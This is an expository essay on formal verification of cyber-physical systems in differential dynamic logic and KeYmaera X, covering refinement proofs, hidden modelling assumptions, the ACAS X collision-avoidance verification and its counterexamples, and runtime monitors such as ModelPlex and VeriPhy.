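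Replaying a proof can fail even when the system hasn't changed. The competition's nonlinear problems have been the same for years, yet KeYmaera X proved six fewer of them from scripts in 2026 than in 2025. Between the two competitions, its developers moved the prover to a new version of Scala, the language it is written in, but the report gives no reason for the six lost proofs. Anyone who wants to rerun a proof throughout the life of a vehicle has to maintain the prover too, or keep a working copy of the old one.

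### Contracts and refinement

Different teams usually build the components of a large machine, and contracts let each team verify its own component. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A further proof shows that each component's assumptions follow from the guarantees of the components connected to it. A supplier who replaces a component only has to prove that the new one meets the old contract. If it can't, perhaps because a new sensor reports less often, the components connected to it may need new proofs too. *Parallel Composition and Modular Verification of Computer Controlled Systems* (2019) develops modular proofs of this kind for dL, and KeYmaera X has tactics for component-based verification.

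Refinement is better suited to changes in a program's structure. As in the seL4 proof, the new program refines the old one if the old one can do everything the new one can, so a safety theorem about the old program also covers the new one. An extension of dL can express "new refines old" as a formula that people can prove like any other. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) uses such formulas to transfer a safety proof from the old design to the new one. The remaining proof concerns only the part that changed, and KeYmaera X can sometimes complete it automatically. The method also handles redesigns that add variables.

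Refinement preserves safety but not progress. A controller that always brakes refines the stopping car's controller, because the original controller could already choose to brake. The car stays safe, but a theorem that it can reach its destination no longer applies.

### Moving the highway proof to a neural network

Prebet and colleagues used refinement to connect their highway theorem to a neural-network controller for the same car, and published the size of every proof. Their original controller picks any acceleration that passes a distance check, and otherwise brakes if the other car is in front or accelerates if it is behind. The neural network outputs three numbers, and the software around it brakes, holds the speed or accelerates depending on which is largest.

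The team wrote a second controller that picks three arbitrary numbers, derives the acceleration from them and applies the same distance checks. They proved that this controller refines the original, and then that the whole model with the new controller refines the original model, which let them transfer the safety theorem to the new model.

They also needed a condition to check actual networks against. KeYmaera X can derive one from the controller, but that condition includes accelerations and clock readings that the network doesn't receive. The team wrote a shorter condition on the network's inputs and outputs. They proved it equivalent to the original, assuming among other things that the surrounding software sets the acceleration correctly and that the car is driving behind the other one.

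| Proof | Script size | Time to run | Prover steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemma about the motion, car behind | 48 | 21.4 s | 15,378 |
| Original model is safe, car behind | 84 | 14.7 s | 21,068 |
| Lemma about the motion, car ahead | 97 | 14.5 s | 17,456 |
| Original model is safe, car ahead | 110 | 16.4 s | 25,689 |
| New controller refines the original | 143 | 4.1 s | 2,446 |
| New model refines the original | 88 | 2.9 s | 3,716 |
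| New model is safe, car behind | 8 | 1.2 s | 24,942 |
| Shorter condition is equivalent | 326 | 104.6 s | 11,902 |

According to KeYmaera X's documentation page *object Statistics*, script size is the number of tactic operators. Like the line counts in the ground-robot study, these figures don't measure the hours people spent.

The transfer worked very well. The new safety theorem took 8 operators and no arithmetic solving. Its proof has 24,942 steps including lemmas, but the original theorem and the model refinement account for 24,784 of them, leaving 158 steps of new reasoning.

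Preparing the transfer took much more. The two refinement proofs have 231 operators, compared with 132 for the original theorem and its lemma about the motion. The proof about the shorter condition has 326, more than any safety proof in the table and nearly as many as all four original proofs combined (339). It also took longer to run than the other seven proofs combined. In total, connecting the theorem to a form people could check a network against took 565 operators, over 60 per cent of all the script in the table. A plan that allowed only for the central theorem would have left out most of this work.

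The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in human effort. Somebody had to work out the distance conditions that the safety proofs depend on, and operator counts don't measure that effort. Connecting proofs may be mostly bookkeeping, which better automation could shorten. The team also needed to write them only once for both networks it later checked, although neither passed.

### Changes that need a new argument

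The table also includes an idea that was easy to reuse even though its proof was not. To find the safe distance for a car driving ahead of another, Prebet and colleagues imagined an observer moving at the speed limit. To that observer, a car that speeds up to the limit looks like a car that brakes to a standstill, so the formula for driving behind carries over with some changes of sign. The car-ahead case still has its own lemma and safety proof, and both scripts are longer than those for the car-behind case.

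Changing a system's dynamics can invalidate a proof even when the equation keeps the same form. Fulton and colleagues model a skydiver whose speed depends on gravity and on a drag coefficient r, which is small before the parachute opens and large afterwards. Suppose that air resistance balances gravity at 5 m/s with the parachute open and at 50 m/s with it closed, and that the invariant keeps the diver below 5 m/s. With the parachute open, the diver's speed approaches 5 m/s but never reaches it. With the parachute closed, air resistance is too weak to keep the diver below 5 m/s, so the proof relies on the controller, which checks that gravity alone can't bring the diver to that speed before the next decision. Only the value of r differs between the two cases, but they need different proofs. Leaving r symbolic therefore lets one proof cover only the values for which the same argument works.

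A new kind of obstacle changes the conditions themselves. Letting the obstacle approach at up to 1.5 m/s raised the stopping car's required distance from 47.0 m to 53.0 m. A car that followed the old guard 50 m from the obstacle could therefore still be moving when they met. The old theorem remains true, but it covers only stationary obstacles.

The highway theorem also covers only two cars, whereas the networks receive data on up to five, including their own. To handle the extra cars, Prebet and colleagues assumed that, among them, each one is faster than the car behind it. Proving safety without that assumption would require a larger model.

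Proving a stronger property of the same robot can require much more reasoning. The slides for *Bellerophon* report the number of "conceptual proof steps", which is far smaller than the number of underlying axiom applications. Static safety took 71 steps, orientation safety 108 and passive friendly safety 140, while proving that the robot can get through an intersection took 440.

In the waypoint study, Bohrer and colleagues began the liveness proof with the loop invariant from the safety proof, so they didn't have to find another one. The part of the invariant that keeps the robot inside a corridor around its path also helped them prove that it reaches the waypoint. The rest of the liveness proof, including the progress functions, was new, and they also had to assume that the robot is still moving and hasn't driven past the waypoint. They think much of the safety effort carries over to liveness,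 but the liveness proof still took about twice as many interactions as the safety proof.

### Maintaining a large proof

The hybrid-system studies mostly report finished proofs, so they contain little information about years of maintenance. The seL4 kernel has a longer history. By 2015, its proofs had grown to about 500,000 lines in 500 files, according to *Proof Engineering* (Klein, Matichuk and colleagues, 2015). Part of that growth came from new theorems, for example about confidentiality and the compiled binary code, so maintenance doesn't account for all of it. One team member described verification as fast and maintenance as "forever." Klein and colleagues say that Isabelle is easy to learn and microkernels are not too bad, but the proof is hard to navigate.

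The effort needed to update a proof after a code change varies widely. In their 2009 paper on the kernel, the seL4 developers described adding a system call that combined a few existing ones. Designing and programming it took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. A much larger change, which added interrupts and new memory management, modified about 12 per cent of the existing prototype code and added another 37 per cent. Programming it took several person-months, and verifying it took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about a third of the time the team had spent on verification until then.

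The old invariants needed only minor adjustments after the large change. Most of the difficulty came from new invariants, because the whole kernel had to preserve them, including code nobody had edited. The same can happen with a hybrid system. Giving the stopping car's controller a new option adds one case to the preservation proof, but a new kind of obstacle changes the invariant, and every option then has to preserve the new one.

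*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, describes tools that help with the routine part of this work. They can apply a single edit across a collection of proofs or move lemmas to where more proofs can use them. This kind of refactoring preserves the meaning of the code or proof. If a change makes an invariant false, somebody has to find a new invariant to repair the proof.

The prover rechecks the whole proof after a change, so a team can see exactly which steps have failed. But Klein and colleagues point out that there is no such thing as a 95 per cent proof. Until the team repairs the last broken step, its theorem applies only to the previous version of the system.

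## Where are the assumptions recorded, and which go unrecorded?

A theorem about a model applies to a real machine only if the theorem's assumptions are true of that machine. Some of those assumptions appear in the formula, but others are not written down anywhere, and the proof can be completed without stating them. The table sorts some of the assumptions in the stopping-car example, where the car must not pass a line at position m, by where they are recorded, if at all.

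| Where the assumption sits | Example | If the modeller overlooks it |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | The brakes work (b > 0) and the car starts with enough room to stop | The proof fails |
| Domain constraint | The controller runs at least every T seconds (t ≤ T) | The proof fails |
| Choice of equations | The road is flat and the braking rate never changes | The proof succeeds |
| Outside the model | The position sensor is accurate, and x and m use the same unit | The proof succeeds |

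The prover enforces preconditions and domain constraints only in the sense that people must write down the ones the proof needs. Without t ≤ T, the car could accelerate for an hour before its controller next ran, so the preservation goal would be false and unprovable. Tests that limit the car's surroundings, for example by capping an obstacle's speed, also record assumptions the proof needs.

Assumptions in the equations are harder to spot because they consist of missing terms or equations. The car's plant has no term for slope, so the road is implicitly flat, and it has no equation for b, so the braking rate is constant.

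Assumptions outside the model go unrecorded. Variables in dL are plain real numbers without units. If a map gives the line's position as 328 (in feet) and the car measures its own position in metres, the theorem still holds, but the car may drive 228 m too far. People also have to decide what counts as a collision. Mitsch and colleagues treat their robot as a single point and enlarge every obstacle to compensate. Their theorem is that the point stays away from the enlarged obstacles, so the real robot is safe only if its software enlarges them by enough.

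### Models that can't crash

A modeller can make the stopping car's proof much easier by moving the safety condition into the domain constraint:

```
ctrl   =  a := A
plant  =  x' = v, v' = a  &  x ≤ m

x ≤ m  →  [(ctrl; plant)*]  x ≤ m
```

This controller only accelerates, yet the theorem is still valid. The proof takes one step, because the domain constraint x ≤ m holds throughout the motion and therefore at its end. Suppose the car is 10 m from the line and moving at 30 m/s. In the model, it reaches the line about a third of a second later and no run continues past that point, whereas a real car would keep going. The same proof works for any other controller, because the domain constraint excludes all motion past the line.

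Such a theorem is vacuous, meaning it holds only because the model leaves out the runs that would break it. Contradictory preconditions also make a theorem vacuous, since anything follows from b > 0 and b < 0 together. So does a controller in which every option's test fails, because then no run gets past the controller.

The original model of the stopping car has a similar-looking domain constraint, v ≥ 0, which is harmless because brakes don't push a car backwards. With any domain constraint, it helps to ask whether the physical world would keep it true no matter what the controller did, which is not the case for x ≤ m.

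Modellers have several defences against vacuous theorems, and each catches different mistakes. One is to give the controller an option with no test attached. For example, the ground robot may always brake, so its controller can't run out of choices. Another is to deliberately break the controller. If somebody deletes the guard on acceleration and the proof still succeeds, the guard wasn't what kept the car safe. This test would expose the x ≤ m model at once.

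Liveness proofs establish that the model can reach a destination, and they can also expose gaps in the preconditions. The ground robot's safety theorems require only A ≥ 0 for its maximum acceleration, so they cover a robot that can't accelerate at all. To prove that the robot reaches a waypoint, Mitsch and colleagues had to strengthen this to A > 0. But a liveness proof wouldn't necessarily catch the problem with the x ≤ m model, because the car can still drive to a point one metre before the line.

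Sometimes a modeller needs a domain constraint that marks a limit without forbidding values beyond it. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) wanted a pilot to be able to react when her climb rate reached an upper limit. The domain constraint "climb rate at most the limit" would have made the limit impossible to exceed, so they wrote two versions of the motion, one for climb rates up to the limit and one for climb rates from the limit upwards. The two versions cover every climb rate and overlap only at the limit, where the aircraft can cross from one to the other. The pilot gets a new decision when it crosses.

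### What each definition of safety assumes about others

The property a team chooses to prove determines what it has to assume about other agents. Mitsch and colleagues' four definitions of robot safety illustrate this. The distances below are for the stopping car at 20 m/s, with obstacles that move at up to 1.5 m/s in every row except the first. For passive friendly safety, the obstacle can brake at 3 m/s² after a one-second reaction time.

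| Definition | Assumptions about obstacles | Distance needed to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | They never move | 47.0 m |
| Passive safety | They stay below a known top speed | 53.0 m |
| Passive friendly safety | They also have a known minimum braking rate and maximum reaction time | 54.9 m |
| Passive orientation safety | They stay below a known top speed, and those out of view keep clear of the robot | 53.0 m to anything in view, and 47.0 m of its path in view |

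The formula for passive safety is "if the robot is moving, its distance to the obstacle is positive", so a collision with a stationary robot doesn't violate it. The theorem thus includes a decision about who is to blame for a collision, though that decision doesn't look like an assumption.

Passive friendly safety adds a second theorem, that once the robot has stopped, the obstacle has some way to stop without hitting it. Mitsch and colleagues couldn't reuse their earlier obstacle model for this theorem, because it lets an obstacle change its velocity instantly. That assumption is cautious when the robot has to avoid the obstacle, but it would make the second theorem trivial, since the obstacle could always stop instantly. They therefore wrote a new model in which the obstacle needs time and distance to brake. The new model also keeps the obstacle on a straight line, so that the robot can't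 force it to swerve.

Orientation safety depends even more on how others behave. If every robot is responsible for avoiding collisions in the 180 degrees in front of it, no two robots collide. With a narrower field of view, two robots driving side by side might collide when their paths cross, and each could treat the other as responsible for avoiding the collision.

Proving liveness requires further assumptions. An obstacle that parks in the middle of an intersection can keep a robot from ever crossing, so the theorem about crossing, unlike the one about passive safety, assumes that the obstacle keeps moving at some minimum speed.

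### The cost of writing an assumption down

The distances above assume perfect sensors and brakes. Mitsch and colleagues extended the passive-safety model by replacing these assumptions, one at a time, with bounds that appear in the formula. The error sizes in the table are illustrative, and the proof figures are from their study.

| Assumption removed | What replaces it | Distance | Lines of script | Time to rerun |
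|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (passive safety) | | 53.0 m | 12 | 268 s |
| The robot knows its exact position | Error of at most 2 m | 55.0 m | 12 | 485 s |
| The robot knows its exact speed | Error of at most 0.5 m/s | 55.1 m | 12 | 404 s |
| Engine and brakes do exactly what the controller asks | They deliver at least 80% | 63.5 m | 21 | 299 s |
| Obstacles change course only when the robot's controller runs | They may do so at any time | 53.0 m | 42 | 335 s |

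Allowing for weak brakes makes the robot drive more cautiously, because it has to plan for full acceleration on good ground followed by feeble braking on a slippery patch, but it makes the proof only slightly longer. When position and speed errors are allowed for, the proof script is no longer than before. These extensions started from a finished proof, so the figures don't show how much work it would take to include sensor errors from scratch, but they suggest that leaving such errors out doesn't always save effort.

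The assumption in the last row was easy to miss. In the original model, the obstacle chooses a velocity, then the robot decides, and then both move, so the obstacle never changes course between two decisions by the robot. This assumption follows from where the loop begins and ends, and isn't stated in the precondition or the equations. Removing it required an extra loop in the model and more than tripled the length of the script, but the safe distance stayed the same because it already allowed for an obstacle approaching at full speed.

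### A proof about a system nobody designed for proof

ACAS X, the collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners, was a harder case than the robot controllers, which were written with verification in mind. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) analysed it in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* while its design was still changing, in close contact with the development team.

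ACAS X gives pilots 16 advisories to change or limit their vertical speed, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". A further message, "clear of conflict", means no action is needed. The advisories are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, where two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They come from a large table of scores. Its designers wrote down probabilities for how aircraft move, a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot, and had a computer optimise the scores. In flight, ACAS X looks up the current situation, interpolates between the nearest entries and adjusts the scores for factors such as closeness to the ground.

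Jeannin and colleagues worked out a safe region for each ACAS X advisory, which is a set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory avoids a near collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, and then compared them with the ACAS X table. They used safe regions because nobody could prove that ACAS X prevents every near collision, as two aircraft may already be too close for any advisory to help. Checking all possible flights from every entry in the table was also infeasible.

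In outline, the model without pilot delay has two aircraft whose horizontal separation r shrinks at the closing speed c. The other aircraft is h higher than the pilot's, and the pilot climbs at rate v relative to it.

```
system  =  keep the current advisory
           ∪  (pick any advisory; ?(other aircraft is in its safe region))
pilot   =  a := *
plant   =  r' = −c, h' = −v, v' = a
           &  climb rate complies, or a is at least g/4 towards complying

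other aircraft starts in the safe region
   →  [(system; pilot; plant)*]  (|r| > 500 ft or |h| > 100 ft)
```

The option to keep the current advisory has no test, so the model can't get stuck when no new advisory is safe. The study's main assumptions are spread over all the places in the first table:

- The precondition puts the other aircraft in the safe region at the start.
- The domain constraint makes the pilot comply, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity (g/4). In a second model, the pilot may first take a limited time to react.
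- The equations keep both aircraft flying straight when seen from above. They also keep the other aircraft's vertical speed constant, which rules out a pilot who reacts or has a collision avoidance system of her own.
- Outside the model, ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly, there is only one other aircraft, and the in-flight adjustments to the scores don't matter.

Jeannin and colleagues justify assuming straight paths by saying that most planes fly straight most of the time, and they list the other restrictions. But a reader with only the formula would have to infer from h' = −v that the other pilot never reacts.

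### How a safe region works

Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The other aircraft will be within 500 feet horizontally after 17.5 seconds.

If the pilot reacts immediately, she accelerates upwards at g/4 for about 3 seconds and then climbs steadily. After 17.5 seconds she is about 399 feet above the other aircraft, and she may be higher still, because the advisory sets only a minimum. The other aircraft is therefore in the safe region.

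If the pilot reacts late, the model allows for the worst case, in which she accelerates downwards at g/3 during the delay. After a 3-second delay, she is still at least 111 feet above the other aircraft when they pass, so the advisory remains safe. After a 5-second delay, she could be about 206 feet below it and then climb to within 100 feet of its altitude before the two have passed. Changing only the assumption about the pilot's delay therefore makes the advisory unsafe. The ACAS X specification allows 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 seconds for one that strengthens it.

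The definition of a safe region refers to every future moment, which suits a proof but makes it slow to check billions of cases. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out the region's boundary by hand, as a set of inequalities with no "for all", and proved in KeYmaera that the two versions are equivalent. Prebet and Platzer later used both versions to try out their method for moving proofs between designs. Once the theorem was proved for the first version, proving it for the second was easy.

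Another lemma covers encounters that aren't head-on. As long as both aircraft fly straight, the three-dimensional problem reduces to a two-dimensional one with a narrower danger zone. This reduction would fail if either aircraft turned, so assuming straight flight in the equations also simplified the rest of the work.

### Comparing 648 billion points

In a small initial comparison in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked 4,461,600 head-on situations in an earlier version of the system's advisory table. In 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent, the advisory was outside its safe region. A different advisory would have been safe in 32,782 of those cases, and no advisory would have helped in the other 11,524.

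The full comparison covered all 648,591,384,375 points in the table's grid. Each point combines distance, closing speed, direction, relative altitude, two vertical speeds and the current advisory. Jeannin and colleagues couldn't use symmetry to skip any points, because an optimised table may contain any value at any point. The proved inequalities reduced each check to simple arithmetic. A point counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the check and another advisory would have passed.

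| | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, or beyond repair | 633.4 billion (97.7%) | 633.0 billion (97.6%) |
| Counterexamples | 15.2 billion (2.3%) | 15.6 billion (2.4%) |

The 97.7 per cent includes points where every advisory fails, and the published totals don't separate these from the safe ones, so it isn't a safety rate. There are slightly fewer counterexamples when the pilot is slower, probably because a delay creates more situations where every advisory fails, and these don't count as counterexamples. The grid is also finer where aircraft are close together, and nobody weighted the points by how often they occur in real flights, so the 2.3 per cent isn't the probability of a bad advisory either.

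### A counterexample that changed the design

In one counterexample, two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The other is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate.

Without any advisory, the two aircraft would pass each other safely. They would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, when they were still 1,840 feet apart horizontally. By the time they came within 500 feet horizontally, the climbing aircraft would be more than 700 feet above the other.

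The table's advisory is "do not climb". The pilot levels off after climbing another 155 feet and stays level while the other aircraft descends towards her. They pass about 67 feet apart vertically, a near collision caused by the advice.

Jeannin and colleagues examined the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. When the paper appeared, the ACAS X team was improving the timing estimation as a result. This is good evidence that the method can find real design faults, although in the earlier study the ACAS X team had independently found some of the same problems through simulation.

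### Why a counterexample may be a false alarm

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples may not be faults. The safe regions assume that the pilot follows one advisory forever, but ACAS X can issue a new one every second. An advisory that would be unsafe if it never changed may therefore be a sensible first step, and in many of the counterexamples ACAS X would have corrected it later. The system is sometimes designed to wait, because pilots who receive too many alarms may start to ignore them.

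Assuming a worst-case pilot also causes false alarms. A situation fails the check if any permitted response leads to a near collision, even one that no sensible pilot would choose. This matters most for "clear of conflict", where the model lets the pilot climb or descend freely until the next advisory takes effect. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their regions may be too cautious, especially for this message.

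The check can also err in the other direction, because it covers only the grid points and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. An advisory can be the best in the middle of a grid cell even if it isn't the best at any corner, so a cell with four safe corners may still contain unsafe advice. The check also leaves out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, which could turn a safe advisory into an unsafe one or the reverse. Including them would have made the comparison several orders of magnitude larger.

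The team discussed three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself: penalising unsafe advisories during the optimisation, adding a penalty to the scores in flight, or checking the final advisory against the region and replacing it if necessary.

### Letting a later advisory correct an earlier one

The follow-up study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), drops the assumption that the pilot follows an advisory forever. In it, an advisory is "safeable" if it is already safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe.

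This relaxation brought new assumptions. In the original theorem, climbing faster than the advisory required was always fine. But a pilot who has climbed too fast can't reverse in time if the next advisory is to descend, so the model needs upper limits on her acceleration and climb rate, typically g/2 and 10,000 feet per minute.

An intermediate version of the model also came close to being vacuous. In it, an advisory has to be safe only up to a time limit, after which ACAS X must issue a new one that passes the test. If none passes, the model excludes that run, so the theorem doesn't cover what happens to the aircraft next. The definition of "safeable" fixes this by requiring that a safe follow-up advisory exist before ACAS X may issue the current one. In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues hadn't formally proved that the system could always find another advisory. Cleaveland and colleagues later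 derived this from the loop invariant of their version.

### Other pilots who manoeuvre

Proofs about turning aircraft predate the ACAS X study. According to Symbolaris' *Case Study*, an overview of work with KeYmaera and KeYmaera X, Platzer and Edmund Clarke published one in 2009 for a roundabout manoeuvre in which aircraft fly around each other in curves. Later work covered any number of aircraft, including newcomers that don't know about a manoeuvre already in progress. But the researchers designed these manoeuvres themselves, so the theorems don't transfer to ACAS X, which gives only vertical advice and leaves the horizontal path to the pilot.

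For ACAS X, Cleaveland and colleagues dropped the assumption that the intruder flies straight and modelled an encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved, in an extension of dL for games, that the pilot with ACAS X has a winning strategy. The other pilot may be confused but isn't trying to cause a crash. The proof still covers her, because a strategy that beats a hostile opponent also beats a confused one.

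The models have to limit the opposing aircraft, because nobody can escape from an aircraft that is more agile in every way. In the models with vertical manoeuvres, the opposing aircraft's vertical acceleration stays below a constant c. In the model with horizontal manoeuvres, the opposing aircraft may change direction and speed, but it can't turn round to chase.

Jeannin and colleagues' original theorem covers every response that complies with the advisory. The newer game theorem covers more behavior by the other aircraft, but it proves only that the pilot has some response that works. If the other aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to g/4, the pilot's winning strategy is to accelerate at g/2, twice the minimum in the ACAS X specification. The theorem gives no guarantee for a pilot who responds at the specified g/4.

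Games also add a new way to get a model wrong, which is to give a choice to the wrong player. Cleaveland and colleagues let the opponent choose the advisory, so the theorem covers every advisory that passes the test. If they had given this choice to the pilot using ACAS X, the theorem would have covered only an advisory of the pilot's choosing, and the prover would still have accepted it.

The table shows what each relaxation cost in their study. Script size counts tactic steps.

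| How long the advisory has to be safe | What the other aircraft may do | Script size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| For ever | Fly straight | 163 | 18 s |
| For ever | Change its vertical speed | 196 | 35 s |
| For ever | Change its direction and horizontal speed | 242 | 35 s |
| Up to a time limit | Fly straight | 540 | 112 s |
| Up to a time limit | Change its vertical speed | 724 | 319 s |
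| Until a later advisory takes over | Fly straight | 3,402 | 1,786 s |
| Until a later advisory takes over | Change its vertical speed | 2,782 | 1,404 s |

When advisories have to be safe forever, letting the other aircraft manoeuvre makes the proof script at most about half as long again. Allowing a later advisory to take over makes it about twenty times as long, even if the other aircraft flies straight. One reason is that the pilot's possible paths now have an upper and a lower edge, and the proof has to cover a follow-up advisory from each. There were so many cases that the team couldn't simplify all the arithmetic by hand and left more of it to the solver.

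Cleaveland and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures, because people can often trade manual steps for solver time. The last proof covers a more general theorem than the one before it but is shorter, because the team had learned from the earlier attempt how to organise the cases. Even so, a factor of twenty is hard to explain by differences in proof style.

None of the seven proofs combines correctable advisories with an opponent who changes direction. In all seven, the pilot with ACAS X manoeuvres only vertically. Cleaveland and colleagues list removing both limits as future work.

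## How is a proof about a model connected to the machine that runs?

A proof can't show that its model is realistic, as Mitsch and colleagues point out in the ground-robot study. In principle, engineers could prove that the real machine refines the model, but they would need an exact description of the machine, which nobody has. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives a runtime monitor from the verified model. During operation, the monitor compares what the machine does with what the model allows, and triggers a safe action when the two don't match.

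### Why the obvious checks come too late

The simplest monitor would check the safety condition itself, which for the stopping car is x ≤ m. But that condition fails only once the car is over the line.

Checking the invariant isn't enough either, so the monitor has to check each decision before it reaches the engine. In the earlier example with 40 m left, the invariant held, but one more cycle of acceleration would have left the car too little room to stop. If faulty software accelerates at that point, the next check of the invariant comes too late.

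### Deriving the check by proof

ModelPlex starts by asking whether the verified model could have made the step that the machine is making. Take the car that has to stay on the positive side of a wall and sets its velocity directly. Let p, v and t be its position, velocity and clock before the step, and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ the values afterwards. Angle brackets in dL mean "after at least one run of", so the question becomes a formula:

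```
⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩  (p = p⁺ and v = v⁺ and t = t⁺)
```

If this is true of every step, the machine's whole history is a run of the model and the safety theorem covers it. But the formula contains a loop, an arbitrary choice and a differential equation, so a car's computer can't evaluate it quickly. ModelPlex uses dL's proof rules to replace it with simpler formulas that imply it:

1. It drops the loop. One round is enough, because the monitor runs in every round.
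2. It skips the motion. A differential equation may run for zero seconds if its domain constraint is true at the start, so a decision can count as a step on its own. Only the controller and the clock reset remain.
3. It takes those apart. The clock reset gives t⁺ = 0, and the test gives p + T·v > 0. The arbitrary assignment becomes "there is some v such that", and since v has to equal v⁺, the formula can use v⁺ directly.

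For this car, Prebet and colleagues give the result as:

```
p⁺ = p   and   t⁺ = 0   and   p + T·v⁺ > 0
```

No prover could finish this proof, because the remaining conditions aren't true of every possible step. ModelPlex collects those conditions for the monitor to check against actual values.

The condition p⁺ = p means a decision can't move the car by itself, and t⁺ = 0 means the clock restarts. The inequality limits the car's speed. At 10 m from the wall with T = 0.5 s, a new velocity of −15 m/s gives 2.5, so the monitor accepts it. A velocity of −25 m/s gives −2.5, so the monitor rejects it.

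This controller monitor needs almost no extra human work once the model has a proof. KeYmaera X derived four of them automatically for the 2016 study, each in under 25 seconds. The monitors ranged from 12 arithmetic and logical operators for a water tank to 163 for a car that obeys variable speed limits. Checking such a formula is also quick, because the time grows only in proportion to the formula's length. The doubly exponential running time of real arithmetic arises when a solver has to decide whether a formula holds for all numbers, which happens before the machine is switched on.

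### A safe action to fall back on

When the controller monitor rejects a command, a fallback action replaces it. The guarantee holds only if the fallback also passes the monitor in every state that the invariant allows. For the car at the wall, setting the velocity to zero works, because p > 0 implies p + T·0 > 0. The stopping car can brake, which its model always permits.

A rejected command therefore does not make the system less safe. The theorem still applies however bad the controller is, so the controller can be a black box, even a neural network. In the waypoint study, Bohrer and colleagues chose maximum braking as the fallback, although steering would sometimes have needed less braking power. They wanted the monitor and the fallback to be simple because both have to be correct.

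Some machines have no such action. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and the ACAS X study found situations in which no advisory would have prevented a near collision.

### When the world doesn't fit the model

The controller monitor can't detect a slipping wheel or a wall that moves, so a plant monitor compares successive sensor readings with the modelled physics. For the car, an exact version would require p⁺ = p + v·t⁺, with t⁺ between 0 and T, but real sensor readings would almost never satisfy the equation.

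*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) takes a looser condition from the safety proof, which depends on the car having enough room for the rest of the control cycle, not on its exact position. Suppose the car was 10 m from the wall and has been driving towards it at 15 m/s for 0.2 s. The model predicts that the car is now 7 m from the wall. The looser condition requires only that it is more than 4.5 m away, which is as far as it could travel in the remaining 0.3 s.

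A failed plant-monitor check is much more serious than a rejected command, because the theorem no longer covers what happens next. VeriPhy's code raises an alarm and hands control to unverified recovery software. Braking is probably still sensible, but it may not help if the brakes have failed or the wall is moving. The monitor also detects a deviation only after it has happened, when the car may already have hit something.

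Mitsch and Platzer deal with the delay by adding a prediction monitor, which checks before a command takes effect that the machine would stay safe even if the physics deviated from the model by up to a stated amount. If the car's real velocity may differ from the commanded one by 1 m/s, the condition becomes p + T·(v⁺ − 1) > 0. At 10 m from the wall, the limit tightens from −20 to −19 m/s. As long as the deviation stays within its bound, the car is still safe when the plant monitor first detects it. Without a bound, safety at that point can't be guaranteed, because anything could happen between two sensor readings.

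Mitsch and Platzer show the monitors working together in a simulated water tank whose controller runs every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller commands too much inflow. The controller monitor rejects the command, and the fallback drains some of the water. Later, the level rises slightly faster than the commanded flow would raise it. The controller monitor doesn't react, because the command was acceptable. A monitor for the whole model detects the discrepancy at the next reading and triggers the fallback. The disturbance is small enough that the fallback prevents an overflow.

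Monitors that include the physics were harder to derive than controller monitors. For the car with variable speed limits, the monitor for the whole model had 19,850 operators, and deriving it in the older KeYmaera took at least 335 manual steps. In 2016, KeYmaera X couldn't yet derive such monitors for models with more difficult differential equations.

### Quantities that nobody can measure exactly

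The conditions so far treat the car's position as known. In practice, the software has only a reading q, which may be off by up to u. The controller has to allow for the worst case, so its condition becomes q − u + T·v⁺ > 0.

The plant monitor can't compare the model with the true position either, so it checks whether some true position within the error bounds would explain the readings. A solver can remove the "there is some p such that" from this condition in advance. For the car, the resulting condition is that the new reading must be within 2u of q + v·t⁺. If the sensor can be off by 0.3 m and the model predicts 7 m, the monitor accepts readings from 6.4 m to 7.6 m.

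Mitsch and Platzer work this out for a water tank with an inexact level sensor, a drifting clock and imprecise valves. The actual disturbance may fluctuate during a cycle, and nobody can observe it. A fluctuating disturbance has the same effect over the cycle as its average, so the monitor checks only whether some constant disturbance within the bounds would produce the same readings.

In the simple version for the car, each check may use a different explanation of the readings. Readings that drift by an extra half metre every cycle would pass every check, even though no single path of the car fits them all. In 2019, Bohrer and colleagues still described deriving monitors from models with explicit sensor errors as ongoing work. The formal guarantees in their waypoint study assume perfect sensing.

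### From a formula to machine code

A monitor formula is about exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. Somebody also has to write the program that reads the sensors, calls the controller and switches to the fallback. VeriPhy generates this program automatically and proves that each step preserves the safety theorem:

1. KeYmaera X builds a "sandbox" around the untrusted controller. The sandbox asks the controller for a command, checks it, replaces it if necessary and sends it to the motors. It then checks the next sensor readings against the plant monitor. KeYmaera X proves the sandbox safe.
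2. VeriPhy replaces each real number with an interval between two 32-bit integers. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown. At −15 m/s, the car must be more than 7.5 m from the wall. If the software knows only that the distance is between 7.4 m and 7.6 m, the answer is unknown and the fallback takes over. A proof in Isabelle shows that whenever the interval version of a check comes out true, the exact version is true as well.
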